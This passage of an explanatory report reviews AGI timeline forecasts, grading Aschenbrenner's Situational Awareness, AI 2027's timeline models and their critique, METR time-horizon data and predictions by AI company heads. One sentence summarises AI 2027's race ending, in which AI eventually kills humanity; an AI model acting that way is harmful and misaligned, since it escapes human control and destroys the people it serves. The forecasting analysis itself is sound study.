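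Aschenbrenner allows for a slower version in which the last 10% of a researcher's job is hard to automate, so the tenfold speed-up arrives by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He expects the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its purpose would be to keep AI out of China's hands and place it under the military chain of command instead of a start-up's board.

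### How his forecasts stand in October 2026

| Forecast | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year | Close to trend overall, with large differences between companies | On track |
| Algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year | Estimates centre near this figure but vary widely | Probably on track |
| The largest cluster uses about 1 GW of power by about 2026 | xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is at about 0.95 GW | Right |
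| The world invests about $500 billion in AI in 2026 | Four companies alone plan about $725 billion of capital spending | Exceeded |
| One big technology company has AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | None reported it | Missed |
| Open models have a much harder time competing | The best are about four months behind | Mostly wrong |
| Key AGI secrets leak to China by mid-2026 | No public proof | Unknown |
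| The US government takes over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 | No takeover | Open, but behind |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet | Open |

The forecasts about effective compute have held up well. The Epoch AI data that exposed the weak input in Cotra's calculation show growth of 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 OOMs, compared with 1 OOM in Aschenbrenner's trends. Those data mostly cover years before he wrote, so they mainly confirm that he read the past correctly. Nathan Delisle checked the forecast's first year in June 2025 and, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an OOM above or below the trend line. Half an OOM is a year's growth in computing power, so a company could be a year behind schedule and still fall within that scatter.

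In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest training cluster at two-year intervals: 0.1 gigawatts in 2024, 1 in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. The last would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Delisle found in mid-2025 that the largest training runs were behind schedule. Builders seem to have caught up since then, although a data centre's size does not show how much of it a company uses to train a single model.

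His investment forecasts were too low. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, doubling every year to reach roughly $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Tom's Hardware, citing *Financial Times* figures, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but unless nearly a third of the $725 billion is unrelated to AI, these four companies alone will exceed his worldwide figure for 2026.

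### Whose revenue he meant

The revenue forecast, which reviewers usually quote as "$100 billion by mid-2026", was about when a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would earn AI revenue at that annual rate. But Aschenbrenner extrapolated the date from OpenAI, whose annual rate had gone from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He assumed that some company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and that the rate would keep doubling every six months, a method he described as very naive.

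His arithmetic also gave a slightly early date. A sum that doubles every six months takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, so $10 billion in early 2025 becomes $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. Starting from OpenAI's actual $2 billion, it reaches $100 billion in December 2026. The table compares that slower projection with the figures reported for OpenAI.

| Date | OpenAI's annual revenue rate | Doubling every six months from February 2024 |
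|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | $25 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $64 billion |
| September 2026 | Near $70 billion, unconfirmed | $72 billion |

The last figure may be unreliable, because Axios attributed it to unnamed sources and a rise from $40 billion to $70 billion within seven weeks would be extraordinary. The two reports may define revenue differently, or the August figure may have been far too low.

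Anthropic has grown faster still. Metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $40 billion in May. Reuters reported, citing one source, that it passed $65 billion by the end of July, which implies a doubling about every two and a half months since the end of 2025.

The forecast failed if taken literally, because no big technology company reported $100 billion a year from AI products by the middle of 2026. It was only slightly early as a forecast about the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in about August, if the reports are right. The miss looks much smaller now than it did in reviews written in the spring.

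### Where the reviewers disagree

Jamie Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, asked Anthropic's Claude to check the essay's main claims against evidence up to March 2026, then had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Harris wrote the prompts and shaped the presentation, but describes the substantive analysis as Claude's. Much of the research and drafting for the two-year scorecard was also done with Claude, though its author takes responsibility for the grades. The scorecard draws on both Delisle and Harris, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

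Some details need checking. Harris gives $60 billion as the highest AI revenue of any company in March, but a commenter replied that Anthropic's was about $20 billion. The scorecard lists 2040 as the median date in the survey of 2,778 researchers, but the published date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. It also reports that expert medians fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. The 2060 date resembles the researchers' forecast, while the 2033 date is the Metaculus community's, so much of the apparent fall comes from comparing different groups.

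The reviewers agree that investment grew faster than Aschenbrenner expected and that it is still unclear whether AGI will arrive by 2027. They disagree about China. Harris says Aschenbrenner foresaw most of the specifics, including China's progress with chips and its interest in spying, but not that Chinese companies would innovate on their own. Commenters on Harris's review saw little sign of an arms race. They pointed out that Chinese companies spend far less than American ones and that Beijing has discouraged imports of some Nvidia chips, which would be odd if it were racing to build AGI.

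The most specific claim about China is the hardest to grade. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Successful spying usually stays secret for years, so the lack of public proof is only slight evidence against the forecast.

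The only clear failure on the scorecard is the claim that open models would fade. Aschenbrenner put it more mildly in the first chapter, writing that open source would have "a much harder time competing". A commenter argued that open models are still well behind and that investors clearly believe the leading companies have an advantage. But Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their methods like military secrets, and a rival who can download a similar model a few months later has much less reason to steal one. Even the milder claim therefore looks mostly wrong, and the mistake weakens his case for a government project.

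In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach (2026) finds most of the technical forecasts correct or on track but thinks the political ones have mostly failed so far. The leading companies have not merged, Congress has not provided trillions of dollars, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced H200 chips to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The government has bought AI for military use, but as a customer. Dubach attributes the difference to political coalitions being less predictable than chips and power stations.

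Dubach is most impressed by the essay's forecast about models that think for longer, since OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, only months later. The forecast deserves somewhat less credit because Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until shortly before the essay appeared, and the company must have been developing o1 by then. Dubach acknowledges that insiders have an advantage but still sees real foresight.

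This success also complicates Aschenbrenner's original argument. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), the record of a reading group, describes OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger base model than GPT-4, as a disappointment and the later reasoning models as a great leap. It raises the question of whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump he predicted came entirely from unhobbling. His forecast of AI capabilities would then be right, but his reason for it would be weaker, because he could count the orders of magnitude of training compute and had no comparable measure for unhobbling.

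Every scorecard has the same problem, which is that the things that are easy to count are inputs. Aschenbrenner predicted spending, power and chips well, but his central inference was that these would produce an automated researcher by the end of 2027. Benchmarks offer some support. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from about 60% when he wrote to 94% in 2026, while specialists score about 80% in their own fields. Progress in automating research itself is further behind. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising.

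### How AI 2027 reached its dates

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Kokotajlo already had a good record from his 2021 story about the years to 2026, and Lifland is an experienced forecaster. Both work for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI eventually kills humanity, while in the other they slow down and keep control.

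The first milestone in AI 2027 was a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task in AI research as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but faster and more cheaply. AI 2027 estimated when this milestone would be reached partly from METR's measurements of time horizons. The AI Futures Project now uses a similar milestone, the automated coder, which can fully take over an AI company's coding.

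METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that nearly always completes tasks that take people ten minutes, completes half of one-hour tasks and rarely completes eight-hour ones has a horizon of one hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

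Suppose an automated coder needs to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. In March 2025 the best model managed that rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The gap is a factor of 8,000, or 13 doublings. The date depends enormously on how long each doubling takes:

| Assumption | Time for 13 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes seven months | 91 months | October 2032 |
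| Every doubling takes four months | 52 months | July 2029 |
| The first takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before | 30 months | September 2027 |

These round numbers only illustrate why the scenario could reach 2027; the authors ran many simulations with a range for each input. They gave substantial weight to the third kind of growth, in which the doublings keep getting shorter, because they thought the skills needed for a very long task may differ little from those needed for a long one. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project too.

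For their second method, Lifland and his colleagues estimated when AI would reach a high score on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, and then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as working in a very large codebase.

Both methods assumed that AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026. A superhuman coder then raises the overall speed of research to about five times what it would be without AI, and an AI that surpasses the best human researchers raises it to about 25 times. The authors thought that people would need about four years to get from the first system to the second without AI's help. At five times the speed, it would take almost ten months, and at 25 times, less than two months. Because research speeds up along the way, the step takes about half a year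 in the scenario.

Early evidence went against this assumption. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools dated from early 2025, and AI tools have improved greatly since. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, which is compatible with the scenario's 50% speedup.

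### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the third kind of growth. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With T at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever the curve starts, so the formula produces an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today. If models could manage only one-second tasks in March 2025, the horizon would still become infinite in July 2028.

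titotal also showed that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not match the model they had actually run. In the second method, the careful analysis of RE-Bench hardly affected the result, because most of the time came from the authors' guesses about the remaining gaps. titotal's conclusion was that people should not base important decisions on such a model.

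Lifland replied the same month, accepting several of the errors and correcting the graph and parts of the explanation. But he defended the idea that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. He argued that if AI eventually beats people at software tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit, whereas a curve that doubles at a constant rate stays finite at every date. He also argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that a flawed explicit model can be better than an unstated guess.

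Lifland's argument shows that growth must speed up at some point if AI is to surpass people at tasks of every length. It doesn't show that growth had begun to speed up by 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. On both points, titotal was right that AI 2027 had little evidence, and a forecast of 2027 rather than 2029 or 2032 depends on these assumptions.

### What METR has measured since

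| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

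Between February 2025 and February 2026 the horizon grew about twelvefold, doubling every three to four months. Extending the trend from 2019, one doubling every seven months, would have predicted a horizon of only about three and a quarter hours by the end of that period. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Using later data, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project both estimated a doubling time of a little over four months.

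The results do not yet settle the argument with titotal. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it should reach eight hours in February 2026. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it should reach about 10.5 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours is closer to the second prediction, but its margin of error easily includes both.

More data of the same kind may not help, because METR's tasks are too short to measure the best models well. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It needs many tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the length at which the model fails half the time, and few of its tasks take people more than a day or two. METR's chart could look much the same whether AI can now manage tasks of twenty hours or of two weeks. *AI 2027* predicted that by the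 spring of 2027 AI would handle tasks that take people years, which is far longer than anyone can currently measure.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, as in other benchmarks, since METR can score many of them automatically.

### The authors' own grades

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario by calculating a "pace" for each numerical prediction. The pace is the time it took to reach the current real-world value in the scenario, divided by the time that has actually passed. For example, if a benchmark score rises steadily from 40% to 80% over ten months in the scenario, it reaches 66% after six and a half months. If the real score is 66% after ten months, the pace is 6.5 / 10, or 65%.

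The authors also found that overall progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75%. A later update put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 70% it would arrive around January 2028, and at 90% around June 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, which is doubtful. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so a slow start would delay the systems that are supposed to make later progress faster.

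Averaging also hides differences between predictions. Money and computing power could be on schedule while AI's contribution to research is far behind, and that contribution matters much more to the scenario's ending. The authors are also grading their own work, although they published an unflattering result and explained their method.

### Later, then earlier

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. AI 2027 says that 2027 was the single most likely year when the writing began, which is different from the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, but thinks AGI could arrive decades later, their median might be 2030. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and Lifland's was a few years later.

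Both men then moved their dates back. By November 2025 Kokotajlo's median was around 2030. At the end of December the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully replace programmers. The original dates had relied partly on the higher estimate.

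In April 2026 the dates moved forward again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported these medians for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

They had shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time, and the newest programming agents had impressed them. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but shifts of a year and a half within about three months show how much these dates depend on a few recent measurements. With 13 doublings to go, for example, shortening the doubling time from five and a half months to four brings the date forward by more than a year and a half. The authors' next revision will have to rely more on other evidence, because METR's tasks can no longer measure how quickly the best models are improving.

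## What the heads of AI companies have predicted, and which predictions have come due

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their median dates and explain each revision. The heads of AI companies mostly give dates in interviews, essays and social-media posts, and tend to say "probably" or "maybe" where a forecaster would give a number. They also use the same few terms for very different events.

### What company heads mean by AGI

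OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the term was underdefined, and that he wished everyone could agree that we had already passed AGI and that superintelligence was next.

In January 2026, Kantrowitz put Altman's view to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Marcus (2026) quotes the reply in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis rejected the view and said that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. He would also require physical skill, and he thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" this standard.

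Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes it as training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports a knowledge cutoff of 1901 and the goal of reproducing Einstein's 1905 discoveries. Almost no human would pass either version, so a system could fail and still be able to do most people's jobs.

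Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, sets a lower standard. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can complete tasks on its own, even ones that take hours, days or weeks. It doesn't need a body, which makes the definition easier to meet than Hassabis's.

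Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has used AGI to mean AI "smarter than the smartest human". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2024 that he had no short definition of AGI. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", but he gave no date, so nobody can judge whether the prediction was right.

### Predictions whose dates have passed

By September 2026, the site AI Forecast Ledger had graded three predictions by company heads, one each from Musk, Amodei and Altman, all as missed. The site deliberately picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably less accurate than the rest. The table includes these three and some less famous ones.

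| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2011 | A "proto-AGI" that has learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Late by at least two years |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, possibly in two or three years | August 2026 | Probably right |
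| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | 2026 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly right |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for code in general |
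| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

Musk's prediction is the clearest failure, though one could argue that AI already knows more than any individual. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. This implies that he did not think it had arrived in 2025.

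### AI's share of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code. He added that it might be writing essentially all code within a year, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with.

Anthropic later published a lower figure. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code engineers merged into its shared software in May. Some headlines gave a share above 90%. The figures may count different things, because AI also writes a lot of experimental code that nobody merges.

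Even if the higher figure were right, the prediction would still be wrong, because it was about code in general. Anthropic's share should be well above average, since its engineers have early access to its models and strong reasons to use them. In early 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said AI wrote about half of its code.

Amodei was nevertheless right that AI would write a growing share of code, and he came closer than many people expected. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anyone who expected it to still be below half in mid-2026 was further off about Anthropic than Amodei was.

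A high AI share of the code can also overstate how much of engineers' original coding AI has replaced, because total output may have grown. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that the number of lines Anthropic's engineers produced tripled in a month after programming agents arrived. If an engineer's daily output rises from 100 lines to 300 and AI writes 80% of the new total, the engineer still writes 60 lines. AI has then replaced only 40% of the original coding, and the engineer has 240 AI-written lines to check.

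### Agents at work

Altman said that AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produced in 2025. Programmers began handing whole tasks to agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code that year, which is a reasonable reading of the first part. There is much less evidence that agents materially changed companies' output. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business, and only 39% reported that AI of any kind had affected earnings.

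AI Forecast Ledger's verdict of "missed" therefore seems a little harsh, although it is fair if every part of Altman's claim has to be true.

Zuckerberg's claim failed for a related reason. By the end of 2025 AI could write code as well as many mid-level engineers, but those engineers also maintain a system for months and find out what their colleagues need. In April 2025 he made a narrower prediction, that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its Llama models. That period ended in October 2026. Meta has since replaced Llama with a new family of models, and checking the prediction would require Meta's internal records.

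### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach them. He gave no test for what would count as an intern.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration* describes the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities.

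The main doubt is how much help the system needs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, and a task that takes a researcher several days would probably need more help.

Interns can ask for help, so the claim is compatible with this evidence. But OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition and did the measuring. The announcement is good evidence that its agents do useful research work, and weaker evidence that Altman forecast anything precisely. The 2028 goal will be easier to assess if OpenAI says beforehand how much help an automated researcher may have.

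### Two earlier predictions from Legg and LeCun

Legg's proto-AGI was a more modest goal than AGI. The closest early match was probably Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 that could describe images, hold a simple conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato could not process sound, so even dating proto-AGI to 2022 is generous.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known dissenter among the industry's leaders. In January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that no system trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He was clearly wrong about this, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer such questions within about a year. His wider argument could still be right, because answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move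 one.

### Predictions still open

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2026 | OpenAI has an internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI helps to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | May 2027 |
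| Clark, May 2026 | Companies run almost entirely by AI earn millions of dollars | About November 2027 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 at the latest |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2028 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Superintelligence, possibly | About 2028 |
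| Legg, October 2023 | A 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can design its own successors | End of 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | October 2029 |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Large language models are no longer the central part of AI systems | January 2030 |

Altman's remark to *TIME* has the nearest firm deadline but will be the hardest to check, because the system would be internal and the test is whether Altman himself would call it AGI. If he says in December that OpenAI has such a system, his prediction will have met that test, but outsiders will still need another standard to judge the system.

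Amodei's Davos prediction shows why predictions should be graded on their original wording. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amodei said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said "I don't know" and then that AI might be six to 12 months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do. He didn't say there that developers would lose their jobs in that time. A grader who used Kahn's version would mark Amodei wrong in January 2027 for a stronger claim than he made.

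Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer, so no outcome in 2026 can contradict him. His colleague Jack Clark made a more definite prediction. *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* (Marcus, 2025) quotes him expecting such systems in "late 2026, or early 2027", and Anthropic gave the US government the same dates in March 2025.

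With a few months left, the requirement to work alone for weeks looks the furthest from being met. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so a longer horizon could go unnoticed. But OpenAI's agents needed enough help on much shorter tasks that it is unlikely any company is hiding a system that can work unsupervised for weeks. Amodei gave a more useful forecast in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% confident powerful AI would arrive within ten years and that the odds of it arriving in one to three years were roughly even.

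Antena 3's *Inteligența artificială se apropie de un punct SF* reports predictions Clark made in a lecture in Oxford. His Nobel Prize prediction needs stricter wording, because AI has already contributed to a discovery that won one. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If Clark meant that AI would do most of the work, that would be new, though the committee might take decades to recognize it with a prize. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, thinks AI will help prize-winning scientists but doubts that it will soon conceive and carry out such work alone. In 2026 he predicted that AGI will not arrive this decade.

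LeCun's prediction is the opposite of most of the others, and equally bold. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build "world models" that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions. Kahn quotes him as saying language models have succeeded because "language is easy". LeCun says we lack domestic robots because current AI systems don't really deal with the real world. If companies are still building their best systems around language models in 2030, he will have been wrong about the technology even if AGI has not arrived.

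### Whose dates have moved

Hassabis's date has moved closer faster than anyone else's.

| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade; also five to ten years | About 2030, or 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Three to four years | 2029 or 2030 |
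| About June 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces several of these steps, and the last comes from a profile in the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. Ten months after Hassabis said five to ten years, the earliest date in his range had moved about two years earlier, and the latest date about six years earlier.

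Marcus has a point when he contrasts Hassabis's January and June forecasts, but some of the difference was already there in January. On one Davos stage Hassabis stood by a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and in another interview there he said five to ten years. The second range begins in 2031, but the first forecast gives a 50% chance before then. He may speak loosely about ranges, in which case his forecast shifted less during 2026 than the table suggests.

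Other remarks by Hassabis also make the shift hard to interpret. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that in January he expected AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, with continual learning among the unsolved problems. In April he still named continual learning and memory as gaps. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, but says he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. Since August he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair, and no longer runs the laboratory day to day.

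Legg is known for never changing his date, and his median has slipped by only about a year since 2011, which is remarkably little for a forecast made before most of the important developments in deep learning. In 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its most likely year was 2025 and its mean was 2028. The late dates pull the mean above the median, so those two figures imply a 50% chance by about 2027 and a chance of somewhat over 40% by now. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance by 2028.

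Hassabis remembers the original estimate as twenty years from 2010, which would be 2030, two years after the date Legg is known for. He told a podcast that DeepMind was "pretty much on track", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

In 2020 and again in 2024, Musk expected AI to surpass humans by about 2025. NDTV quotes the 2024 prediction, which put this one to two years away. Once 2025 had ended, he moved the date to 2026 or 2027, which was still one to two years away.

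Altman's predicted date for superintelligence has moved closer. In September 2024 he thought it was possible in "a few thousand days". If that means 2,000 to 3,000 days, the date falls between 2030 and the end of 2032. The following month LeCun said this was compatible with his own estimate of several years to a decade for human-level AI, although he thought it could easily take much longer. By February 2026 the two no longer agreed, because Altman was talking about superintelligence within roughly two years.

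Amodei has changed his forecast least among those who expect transformative AI soonest, but his date is now a little later. Asked in Davos whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, he answered that it would not turn out to be "that far off". He said he could easily see the process taking a few years, because AI cannot speed up every step, such as manufacturing chips and training models.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares when Amodei, Hassabis and a group of researchers expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community all moved their forecasts later during 2025. Everyone in the comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch says some of the forecasters' definitions match its own only loosely, so the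 direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact dates.

### What Anthropic's employees expect

Company heads might be unusual even within their own companies. Anthropic partly tested this in August 2026, when it asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published on 16 October, reports the results.

The staff sample was 1,334 people from every department. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the public could answer "don't know", while employees had no such option but could skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out.

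In one set of questions, respondents were asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would use AI for them.

| Question | US adults or workers | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
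| AI can do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |

The 91% is the share of employees who expect such a discovery to be possible, not the probability that it will happen. An employee who thought it barely more likely than not would have given the same answer as one who was certain. Public opinion may also be moving. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 44% of adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when Morning Consult repeated the question in September.

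The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today and disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid argues that access to better models cannot explain the whole gap, because that access should also have led the groups to give different answers about the present. Employees do report saving more time with AI, however. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a suitable task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the public.

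Differences in occupation explain some of the rest. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expected it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030. That is 12 percentage points above the average for all workers, or about a quarter of the gap between that average and the figure for Anthropic's staff. The remaining 35 points could reflect Anthropic's unusual work, the kind of people who join it, or their financial interest in its success.

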